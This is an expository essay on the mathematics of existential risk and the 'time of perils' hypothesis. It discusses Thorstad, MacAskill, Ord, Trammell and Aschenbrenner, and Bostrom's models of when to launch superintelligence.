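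A sudden jump in value is harder for Thorstad to dismiss. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to his later work, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that even a civilization certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years might first create enormous value, for example by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century, but after five centuries each century becomes a million times as valuable as this one. Humanity has about a 33% chance of lasting that long, so even without a time of perils, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 33,000v.

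So reducing a high and lasting risk can still have astronomical value, provided that the jump is very large and comes soon. If the jump came after fifty centuries, the cut in risk would be worth only about 1.5v. The argument also requires that a million times as many happy minds are a million times as good. Many people reject this, though Thorstad does not dispute such views here. The technology that made the jump possible might also raise the risk.

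### If the cut lasts longer

An action today might also reduce the risk in later centuries. For example, people could found an institution that guards against dangerous technologies for three hundred years. On the constant-risk model, however, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N × v, because the risk then returns to its previous level. The institution would therefore be worth at most 3v.

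Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century from now on. Humanity's future is then worth v[1 − (1 − f)r]/[(1 − f)r] instead of v(1 − r)/r, and the difference comes to:

[f/(1 − f)] × v/r

If the risk is 20% a century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only 0.56v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. Even after the larger cut, humanity faces a risk of 2% a century and lasts fifty centuries on average. But the value climbs steeply as the cut approaches 100%. Permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% would be worth nearly 10,000v.

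That action would itself end the time of perils, so this reply, like the hypothesis, requires a reason to expect very low risk for a very long time. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will have descendants in millions of years. His doubt is reasonable for any particular institution, but people wouldn't have to design the permanent arrangement now, only help later generations reach one.

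The model also lets us estimate the value of ending the dangerous period sooner. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for twenty centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 3v, but shortening the period to nineteen centuries is worth about 29v. That is about as much as eliminating all of this century's risk, because either way humanity has one fewer dangerous century to survive. Bringing safety forward by even a decade or two might therefore do as much good as making the present a little less dangerous.

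### Three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) turns from his own model to others' published calculations. He argues that they treat a risk over all of history as if it were a risk in one century, ignore other dangers, and assume that the population will be as large as its surroundings can support. The journal *Ethics* published a version of the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

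Thorstad's blog post on the paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, opens with a calculation by Bostrom. From what he considers a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future human lives, Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this holds only if the total risk over the whole future falls by that amount. If that future lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of surviving it. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century.

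Suppose instead that the cut affects only this century, and that each century has a billion people who live a hundred years each, as in Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives. If the risk stays at 20% per century, survivors of this century can expect five centuries, counting this one, and the cut is worth 50 lives. If the risk falls to 0.01% when this century ends, the cut is worth about 100,000 lives. If it falls to one in ten million, the cut is worth about 63 million. Bostrom's estimate of the cut's value is therefore nearly right for someone who expects almost perfect safety after this century, but two million times too high for someone who expects no improvement. Since Bostrom expects risk to be very low after technological maturity, the fault in his calculation is that it leaves this assumption out.

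Thorstad illustrates the second mistake with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes. As *Summary* explains, their calculation leaves out the other ways humanity might die out, so it overstates how much of the future preventing a pandemic would save. Ord estimates the risk at one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in six from all causes combined. If those risks were constant, a 1% cut in the pandemic risk would be worth 0.002v, compared with 0.01v if there were no other dangers. The correction is much larger when the biological risk is small. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 a century and the total were 20%, ignoring the other dangers would exaggerate the value by a factor of 2,000.

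When Thorstad makes this correction and also limits the benefit to this century, GiveWell's recommendations come out ahead of reducing biological risk, perhaps by several powers of ten. Such a calculation should include other dangers, but how much they matter depends on how long they last. If the other dangers together pose a 20% risk per century and end after two centuries, they reduce the value of preventing a pandemic by about a third.

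The third mistake is about population. MacAskill has imagined a future with 50 quadrillion people. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if women have 1.8 children on average, at most about 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. Some groups have many more children than others and might eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children don't always keep their parents' norms, and that the process would take centuries.

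Thorstad also considers more expansive futures, such as one modelled by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity settles space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and fills every place it reaches. In that future, the risk of extinction must stay below about 1.34% a century for reducing existential risk to do more good than a rival project with near-term benefits. If people pause for a thousand years at each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.145%. Both figures are far below pessimists' estimates of the risk, at least for this century.

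Population forecasts are weak evidence about the distant future, though. A birth rate of 1.8 children per woman produces a dwindling population only if it lasts for many generations, and people could raise it at any point over thousands of years. The forecasts also don't cover digital minds. Thorstad has shown that large populations aren't the default, but there could still be a fair chance of them.

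### A small chance of lasting safety

Bentham's Bulldog answers the paper by arguing that a small chance of an enormous future is enough to make preventing a catastrophe very valuable. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever bring existential risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that, after we prevent one catastrophe, nothing else destroys humanity before it reaches that state. Preventing the catastrophe is then 100 times less valuable than it would be if safety were certain to follow. But some estimates of the possible future are as high as 10⁵² happy lives. Even if we give that estimate a probability of 0.01% and then divide by 100, the expected value is 10⁴⁶ lives. Similarly, he argues that a 1% chance that people fill the space available reduces the expected value only by a factor of 100.

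Thorstad's own model supports part of this reply. Suppose you give a 1% probability to a danger that lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% probability to a constant risk of 20%. The first possibility contributes 1.6v to the expected value of the 10% cut, and the second contributes 0.1v. The time of perils hypothesis therefore supplies most of the value, even though you think it is almost certainly false. The two possibilities contribute equally when the hypothesis has a probability of about 1 in 1,600.

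Uncertainty about how high the risk is does not by itself make reducing it very valuable, however. Suppose you think the risk is constant but equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The average length of humanity's future is then enormous, but a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth 0.1v, because it is worth that in either case. If the risk is 20%, the cut protects a short future, and if it is 0.01%, the future is long but the cut removes very little risk. It would be a mistake to combine the high risk of the first case with the long future of the second, because neither case has both. The cut is worth much more only in possibilities where the risk is substantial now and very low later.

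One commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the argument used to need only a dangerous technology and a large future population, but now also needs some technology that could remove nearly all other risks, which Bentham's Bulldog expects to be very advanced AI. People who don't believe in such a technology have no reason to accept the new argument. Another commenter observes that in ordinary life, larger promised rewards are often less likely to arrive, and sees no reason why that should change when the rewards are astronomical.

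Bentham's Bulldog replies to the general form of this second objection in the essay. Larger futures dominate the calculation unless their probability falls at least as fast as their value rises, and he thinks we can't be confident that it does. If we assign even a small probability to it falling more slowly, the largest futures dominate again. He is right that nobody has shown that the fall in probability cancels out the rise in value. But his own probabilities of 10% and 1% are illustrations, and an expected value calculated from them is no better supported than they are.

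The result also depends more on remote possibilities as the imagined future becomes safer. If you give a one-in-a-million chance to a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, that possibility adds only 0.00016v to the value of the cut. If the later risk is one in a billion a century instead, the same one-in-a-million chance adds 16v and outweighs everything else. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of vast rewards control a decision, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

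Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value of survival infinite. Thorstad doubts that humans could create infinite value, since they can reach only a finite amount of space, and he notes that there is no settled theory of how to choose between infinite prospects. A commenter objects that a small chance of infinite value would make every action that leaves such a chance open infinitely valuable, including doing nothing. The calculation would then give no reason to prefer any of these actions over the others.

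## When the period began and how long it may last

The value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on how long the danger will last, but few writers who expect it to pass have estimated its length precisely. Most say "a few centuries", and they disagree about when it began.

### Three starting points

The earliest date commonly given for the start of the period is 16 July 1945, when American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom called the test the first man-made existential risk, because there had been some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because he judges risk by what people knew at the time.

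Ord also dates the period from the arrival of nuclear weapons, but for a different reason. As Mogensen (2022) explains in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Ord holds that this was when human-made risks to our survival first exceeded natural ones. That threshold is low, since natural risk is probably below 0.1% a century. The century after 1945 may well meet it, but 1946 alone might not, because the United States then had only a handful of bombs, far too few to kill everyone.

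A second possible start is the build-up of arsenals in the following decades. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats the build-up as a much greater risk than the first test, because an all-out war was a real possibility and its effects might have been permanent. By this standard, the period begins when people can cause an existential catastrophe and there is a substantial chance they will. If a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think, the date depends on whether those survivors would rebuild.

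The third possibility is that the most dangerous part of the period has hardly begun. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that most of the biggest existential risks "seem to be linked to potential future technological breakthroughs", and gave advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as examples. If the period begins when total risk becomes high, its beginning could therefore fall in the present century. Ord's own figures fit this date better than 1945, since AI and engineered pandemics account for about four-fifths of his one-in-six estimate of total risk.

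Sagan loosely defined the critical time as "the few centuries centered on the year you're reading this book", so his definition doesn't give a specific start date. If "few" means three, someone who read the book when it came out in 1994 would put the start in 1844, a century before the atomic bomb, and someone who reads it today would put it in 1876.

The choice of date affects what we can learn from having survived so far. If the period began in 1945, humanity has already lived through 81 years of it. If the risk were a steady 20% a century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 83%, so our survival is hardly any evidence against a risk that high. Our survival also provides no evidence about the risks from technologies that nobody has built yet.

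### What writers say about the length

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects what Parfit wrote on the subject. It also describes a "value lock-in view", which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, people will soon build AI more capable than themselves, and the AI or whoever controls it will be able to impose its values on the whole future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could greatly speed up technological progress.

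| Author | Stated length | What would end the period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan, 1994 | "the few centuries centered on the year you're reading this book" | People limit dangerous technologies and settle other worlds | Rough description of an era |
| Parfit, 2011 | "the next few centuries" | People act wisely, and can then spread through the galaxy | Assertion, without a supporting estimate |
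| Bostrom, 2013 | "the next few centuries" | None given with this phrase | Span over which he judges total risk to be significant |
| Ord, 2020 | "the next few centuries" | Humanity protects itself, or loses its potential | Forecast based on how high the risk is |
| Value lock-in view, as MacAskill describes it | "just a few decades or a century" | Someone's values gain permanent control | Forecast that depends on advanced AI |
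| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | "a century in a decade" | None given with this phrase | Forecast of technological progress, not of danger |

The agreement on "a few centuries" is weaker than it looks. Bostrom uses the phrase for the span over which he judges the risk, and the risk might continue afterwards. Thorstad uses it in a hypothesis that he states in order to test. Sagan's figure changed. In 1963 he thought that a civilization would be fairly safe a century after it became able to communicate with others. If we count from 1960, when Drake first listened for signals, that century ends in 2060.

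Ord gives a reason for his estimate of the period's length, but he counts catastrophe as well as safety as a possible end. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have an even chance of destroying its future within four centuries. A very dangerous period is therefore likely to be short even if nobody ever learns to make it safer. None of the estimates in the table is based on measuring how fast institutions or judgement improve, which we would need to know to predict a safe ending.

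### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. In Forethought's summary of their paper, they ask readers to imagine that everything science and technology would achieve by 2125, at the pace of the last hundred years, happens in ten years instead. They write that this acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

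According to Forethought, the amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. Developers are making training more efficient, improving models after training, running larger training projects and using more computing power to run the finished models. Forethought calculates that even if growth slowed to half that rate, the total amount of AI thinking could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. The arithmetic is sound, since half the rate, measured in doublings, is about 4.5-fold a year, which compounds to about three millionfold in ten years.

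The forecast depends on AI being able to meaningfully substitute for human researchers. If it can, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid development even if AI never improves its own software and developers soon stop adding computing power. A century of progress in a decade is only a tenfold speed-up, so they don't assume that a millionfold increase in thinking would bring a millionfold increase in discoveries. Even a tenfold speed-up could be hard to achieve where progress depends on building factories or watching patients for years.

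A decade of this kind would give humanity the technology otherwise expected in 2125, but the forecast doesn't imply that a civilization with that technology would be safe. Sagan's estimate of a few centuries also extends past 2125. His estimate and the new one may be compatible, because three centuries of development at the old pace would take thirty years at the new one. But Sagan expected the danger to end when people learned to limit what they do with technology, and treaties, laws and habits might not change ten times faster just because research does.

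Compressed progress also affects how to read estimates of existential risk. A 20% risk in each of two centuries gives a total risk of 36%. If the same discoveries and dangers came within twenty years, nearly all of that 36% could fall before 2100. Someone who expects rapid AI progress might therefore give a very high figure for this century and a very low one for the next, even if they agree on the total with someone who expects steady progress.

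### The hinge of history

Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "We live during the hinge of history", and in 1984 he had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history. MacAskill thinks that a claim of this kind is probably false. The version he tests is that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources at the time, instead of investing it for later. His main argument has four premises:

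1. If humanity survives and settles other stars, an astronomical number of people will live after us.
2. Before we look at the evidence, we should reason as if we were a random draw from everyone who ever lives.
3. The prior probability that we are among the most influential of them is therefore tiny.
4. Only extraordinary evidence could overcome such a low prior, and we don't have it.

For the first premise, MacAskill supposes that people settle 0.1% of the stars in our galaxy, with a billion people per century around each star for a billion years, which would make a trillion trillion people in total. The second premise, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, is how we would normally reason about a member of a group. If all you know about someone is that they live in Scotland, the chance that they are among its hundred funniest inhabitants is 100 in 5.4 million. By the same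 reasoning, the chance that you are among the million most influential people out of a trillion trillion is one in a million trillion.

The fourth premise is about how far evidence can raise the prior. Even if only a hundred trillion people ever live, the prior is one in 100 million. To raise it to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a typical medical trial with a just-significant result multiplies the odds by about three, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The arguments that we live at the hinge are informal, and he doubts that they deserve more weight than a good trial.

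Any shuffled pack of cards comes out in an improbable order, but if the cards came out in perfect sequence, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way, because faulty reasoning would easily explain why it seems true. People notice their own time more than others, and those who want more action on existential risk have a motive to exaggerate it. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

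In an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) makes a similar point with numbers. The Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the world wars might each have seemed like the most influential time to people living through them. If even one century in a hundred produces misleading evidence this strong, our own evidence can multiply the odds that our century is the most influential by at most about 100.

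MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had never heard of most existential risks, so we should prefer that such a person had passed their money on to us. People in later centuries will probably know more than we do, and may be able to use our money better. This is a reason to think that they will be better at reducing risk, if they exist, but not that they will face more of it. The present could be the most dangerous time in history without being the most influential, if people now can do little about the danger.

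### Where the prior comes from

Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that the argument's conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of prior. He thinks the prior should give early centuries a higher probability, because an event such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values rules out any later one. He suggests using the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events of unknown frequency, under which something that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next.

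*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he favors. Ordinary evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives wrong answers for other superlatives. The first person would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether we start counting from the first humans, the first farms or the first computers. Ord accepted that the rule doesn't suit strength, but said that extinction is different because it rules out everything afterwards. He added that MacAskill's prior seems too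 strong, since it would make extinction in the next century almost impossible before we had looked at any danger.

Ord's point is a good reason to take present danger seriously, but it gives little reason to expect lasting safety. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated risk falls as humanity survives, but so slowly that the chance of avoiding the event forever is zero. The 5% also includes extinction, which would make this century decisive because humanity would have no later ones.

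Mogensen objects to the first premise. Parfit called the present the hinge because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and has a vast future. If we are unsure how long humanity will last, we have to average the probability over long and short futures, and the short ones contribute most of the total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. The probability that you are among the million most influential people from now on is then at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. This probability is still low mostly because it concerns one person among billions. The chance that the most influential million are all alive now is at least 10%.

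Mogensen's objection shows that a dangerous present isn't improbable in advance. It gives less support to the time of perils hypothesis, which combines a dangerous present with a long future for those who survive it, because MacAskill's low prior still applies to that combination.

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that living so early in history is more surprising than also living in its most influential century. If humanity has a vast future, it is already extraordinary that we are among the first hundred billion people. If about a tenth of those people are alive now, also being in the most influential century is only ten times more surprising. It also seems natural for early centuries to matter most, since a small population in one place can lose everything at once. Anyone who finds our apparent position too unlikely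 to believe should therefore doubt that the future is vast, or suspect that we are living in a simulation of an early century.

Shlegeris also shows that assuming the present is ordinary can lead to a gloomy conclusion. If this century is typical and nuclear weapons alone pose an existential risk of 0.1%, humanity probably won't last much beyond a thousand centuries. We can't tell from assuming the present is ordinary whether the risk is low now or high forever.

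### What is unusual about the present

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways that anyone can check. If humanity eventually spreads among the stars, nearly everyone will live in a civilization with many planets. Ours has only one, so a single disaster could reach everybody. Any group also controls a larger share of humanity's resources now than it ever could later, and it can send a message to all of humanity almost at once, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

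Economic growth is also unusually fast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at anything like the current rate must therefore be brief. While it lasts, people make discoveries quickly and are more likely to come across the ones that determine humanity's future. MacAskill considers this the best argument for the hinge claim.

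He replies that these facts make the next few thousand years unusual, not this century in particular. Humanity may stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and growth could continue for many centuries before it hits a physical limit. These facts are therefore much stronger evidence that we live in an unusual era than that the danger is brief.

### One peak or several

Thorstad similarly thinks we would need strong evidence for each part of the assumption that risk is high, will soon fall very far, and will then stay low. Going from 20% to 0.01% means dividing the risk by 2,000.

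Some defenders of the hypothesis reply that every alternative is surprising too if the risk is now 20% per century. Humanity would have had about a one in 10¹⁹⁴ chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at that level, so the risk must have been low and then risen sharply. It may now stay high until humanity destroys itself, or it may fall again. Both possibilities include the same surprising rise, so the rise isn't a reason to doubt one more than the other. Many everyday dangers, such as infections, rise suddenly and then go away if the person survives.

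This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a later fall in risk as absurd. But an infection goes away because the body returns to its earlier state, and humanity is unlikely to forget how to make dangerous weapons. A later fall could also take many forms. It might come only after a thousand years, or reach only 2%. Someone might give a 50% chance to some fall, a 20% chance that any such fall happens within two centuries, and a 10% chance that a fall that early goes as low as 0.01%. The probability of all three is then 1%, which is low but still far above 1 in 1,600, the point at which the possibility of lasting safety begins to account for most of the value of reducing risk.

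The risk might also rise and fall many times, if new technologies repeatedly made humanity's power outgrow its judgement. MacAskill's 2019 post lists later events that might be more decisive than anything today, including a final world war, the founding of a world government and the first settlement of other solar systems.

Suppose that a peak comes every five centuries, that each carries a 20% risk, and that there is almost no risk in between. Humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving the first peak but only about a 1% chance of surviving the twenty peaks in the next 10,000 years. If each peak were half as dangerous as the one before, at 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving all of them, however many came. Humanity could therefore have a long future even with many peaks, as long as later peaks shrink fast enough.

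If risk peaks repeatedly, humanity's survival depends more on how many peaks remain than on how many years they span. Rapid AI progress could bring several peaks within a decade, while slow progress could separate them by centuries of calm. People living in one of those calm centuries might easily conclude that humanity's adolescence had ended. A powerful new technology that caused much less danger than the last one would be better evidence that it had.

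## Whether it is safer to move quickly or slowly

If each year of the dangerous period adds to the chance of catastrophe, humanity should get through it quickly. But some of the danger may come from the changes that would end the period, and rushing those changes could be worse than waiting. Bostrom separated these two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### State risks and step risks

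A state risk accumulates for as long as one stays in a given condition. For example, each century without a defence against asteroids adds to the chance of a fatal impact. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and people face it once, however long they wait beforehand. The usual example is creating the first superintelligent machine. Hurrying doesn't reduce a step risk, and Bostrom points out that running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) mentions that Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk".

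Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and can end that risk by making a transition that carries a step risk of 10%. If it makes the transition now, it has a 90% chance of surviving. If it waits 50 years, it has a 95.1% chance of surviving until the transition begins. Waiting therefore improves its overall chance of survival only if preparation during those years cuts the step risk below about 5.4%, since 0.951 × (1 − 0.054) is about 0.90.

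The result is very sensitive to the state risk. At 0.01% a year, cutting the step risk to 9.5% would justify the same fifty-year wait. Above about 0.21% a year, even eliminating the step risk would not justify it, because humanity would have less than a 90% chance of surviving the wait.

In Binder's model, humanity should wait as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than that year's state risk lowers the chance of reaching it. If the step risk started at 10% and preparation removed 5% of what remained each year, the best time to move would be after about 32 years. The step risk would then be about 1.9%, and humanity's overall chance of survival about 95%.

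The argument for moving quickly assumes that the transition ends the state risk. If nuclear rivalry carried on unchanged after superintelligence arrived, hurrying towards superintelligence would not reduce the danger of nuclear war. The argument for waiting assumes that people use the time to prepare.

### A model of growth and risk

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the model in 2019, and the latest dates from December 2025. They object to earlier models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe, because stopping leaves humanity exposed to any risky technology that already exists.

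Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the mathematics in slides they presented in January 2025. Let δ be the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, and let X be δ added up over the whole future. The chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite.

In the simplest version, δ depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, δ stays constant, X grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain to come eventually. If technology advances twice as fast through a range of levels, humanity spends half as long at each level, and the range adds half as much to X. For example, if a dangerous stage lasts 100 years with a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. If humanity passes through the same stage in 50 years, the chance is 90%.

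Faster growth can still look dangerous for a long time. *Book review existential risk and growth*, posted on the forum LessWrong, imagines a 0.2% annual risk of nuclear war that rises to 0.8% for 50 years and then falls to 0.05%. Humanity would then have a 53% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 500 years, compared with 37% if the risk stayed at 0.2%. But for about the first 250 years, the path with the temporary rise has the lower cumulative chance of avoiding war. People who care mainly about themselves and their grandchildren could reasonably reject it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

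In the fuller version, society chooses how much of its possible consumption to give up for safety at each level of technology. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they give up a larger share. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this change as a "pivot to safety". The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones used the same reasoning in 2007 to explain why societies spend a growing share of income on health as they get richer.

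Existential risk may rise while a society is rich enough to build dangerous technology but not rich enough to spend heavily on safety, then fall as it grows richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Expecting faster growth also makes the future look more valuable, which gives society a reason to spend more on safety at every stage.

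For the risk to fall in this way, people's desire for more consumption must fade quickly enough as they get richer, safety spending must work well enough to outpace the new dangers, and society must choose that spending well. According to a summary of the 2019 version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe" if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

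The risk must also fall fast enough. Falling by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example of existential security, would be enough, but falling as slowly as it does under Laplace's rule would not.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The model so far contains only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend it to dangers from developing a technology, such as an experiment with a new virus, by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If progress doubles in speed, the hazard rate at each level of technology is 2^ζ times as high, but humanity spends half as long at that level. If safety policy stays the same, the total hazard over those levels is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1).

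With ζ = 0, the danger is a pure state risk, and doubling the speed halves it. With ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, because each experiment carries the same risk whenever people run it. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger. This could happen if ten laboratories run new experiments at the same time and so can't learn from one another's accidents, as they could if they took turns.

In January 2025 Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that, with the best possible regulation, acceleration would probably lower total risk or leave it unchanged. In the December version of their paper, they claim more cautiously that some rate of growth minimizes risk, and that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth below that rate makes people poorer and less safe, while growth above it increases both consumption and risk. This is a good argument against permanently stopping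 all technological progress, but it doesn't establish whether AI is now developing faster or slower than the safest rate, because nobody has measured ζ for AI.

### Will rich societies pay for safety?

Thorstad doubts that wealth will end the danger. He objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of existential risk. This assumption fits climate change, but most people who think the risk is high worry more about engineered pathogens and AI, which come from new technology. The later version of the model resolves this objection because risk in it depends directly on technology.

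He also doubts that spending and political will would follow the path in the model, and this objection is harder to answer. The model describes what a planner who decides for everyone ought to do, but no such planner exists. A country that pays to make a global catastrophe less likely bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people who haven't been born. In this respect, existential risk is much more like carbon dioxide than like city smoke. Rich countries cleaned up the smoke over their own cities long before they began to cut carbon dioxide, whose effects are spread over the whole world and many generations.

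Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2024) argument doesn't require perfect policy. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they wrote that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails to a "sufficiently extreme" degree or if acceleration is directly dangerous. They also agree with Thorstad that people have defended the time of perils hypothesis surprisingly little, given its importance.

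However, their own slides include a case in which faster growth is fatal even though speed adds no direct danger. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor, which shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), X comes to 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the same improvement in policy is too slow to keep X finite, and the chance is zero.

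Whether faster growth makes humanity safer depends largely on whether protection against catastrophe speeds up with wealth and knowledge or stays at the slower pace of treaties and politics.

### Changing the order

People might also be able to change which technologies arrive first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. In 2002 he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

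DNA synthesis is an example of a risky technology and a safeguard whose order of arrival matters. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can use software to compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens before filling it. Benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could bypass that check. Manufacturers can build screening into every machine if a reliable method exists before the machines are sold, but adding it afterward would require finding and altering thousands of them.

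Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and the protection against it in 30, with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe in between. The ten unprotected years lower the chance of survival by about 9.6 percentage points. Doubling the speed of all research brings the two technologies forward to years 10 and 15, which shortens the gap to five years and cuts the loss to about 4.9 points. Delaying all research by a decade leaves the gap at ten years. But delaying only the dangerous technology by ten years, or bringing only the protection forward by ten, removes the gap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern acceleration that affects every field alike, so someone can accept them and still want to slow down particular technologies.

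Differential development is difficult in practice because protective and dangerous technologies often come out of the same research. A method for predicting how a virus will mutate can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that invention can hardly be separated from the science behind it, and that banning technology would go against "the whole ethos of the industrial age". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which quotes him, responds that even several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

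Protection can also encourage people to take more risk. Binder warns that selfish developers would accept bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading AI safety techniques "may not always reduce existential risk". For example, a company might refuse to launch a system with an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe but agree to launch one with a 4% chance. A technique that halved the danger would then lead the company to launch, raising the risk from the system from zero to 4%.

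### How long to wait for superintelligence

Superintelligence combines both kinds of risk, because launching it is a dangerous step that might end many other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the decision to launch it to a decision about risky heart surgery. The operation carries a large immediate risk but could give the patient many more years of life. Refusing or postponing it exposes the patient to a small but growing risk every day, though postponing might allow time to find a better surgeon.

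Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their annual risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

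The 97% figure is not Bostrom's advice on how much risk to accept, since people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. His next model includes that option. Everyone faces an annual risk of death of m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r. His formula for the best delay implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at the start. Putting numbers into the formula gives these results:

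| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, it can be better to launch early, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the research is soon finished. Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Giving less weight to distant years, or to the later years of a very long life, generally lengthens the best wait without changing this pattern.

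He then divides the wait into two phases. Until developers can build the system, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects safety work to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

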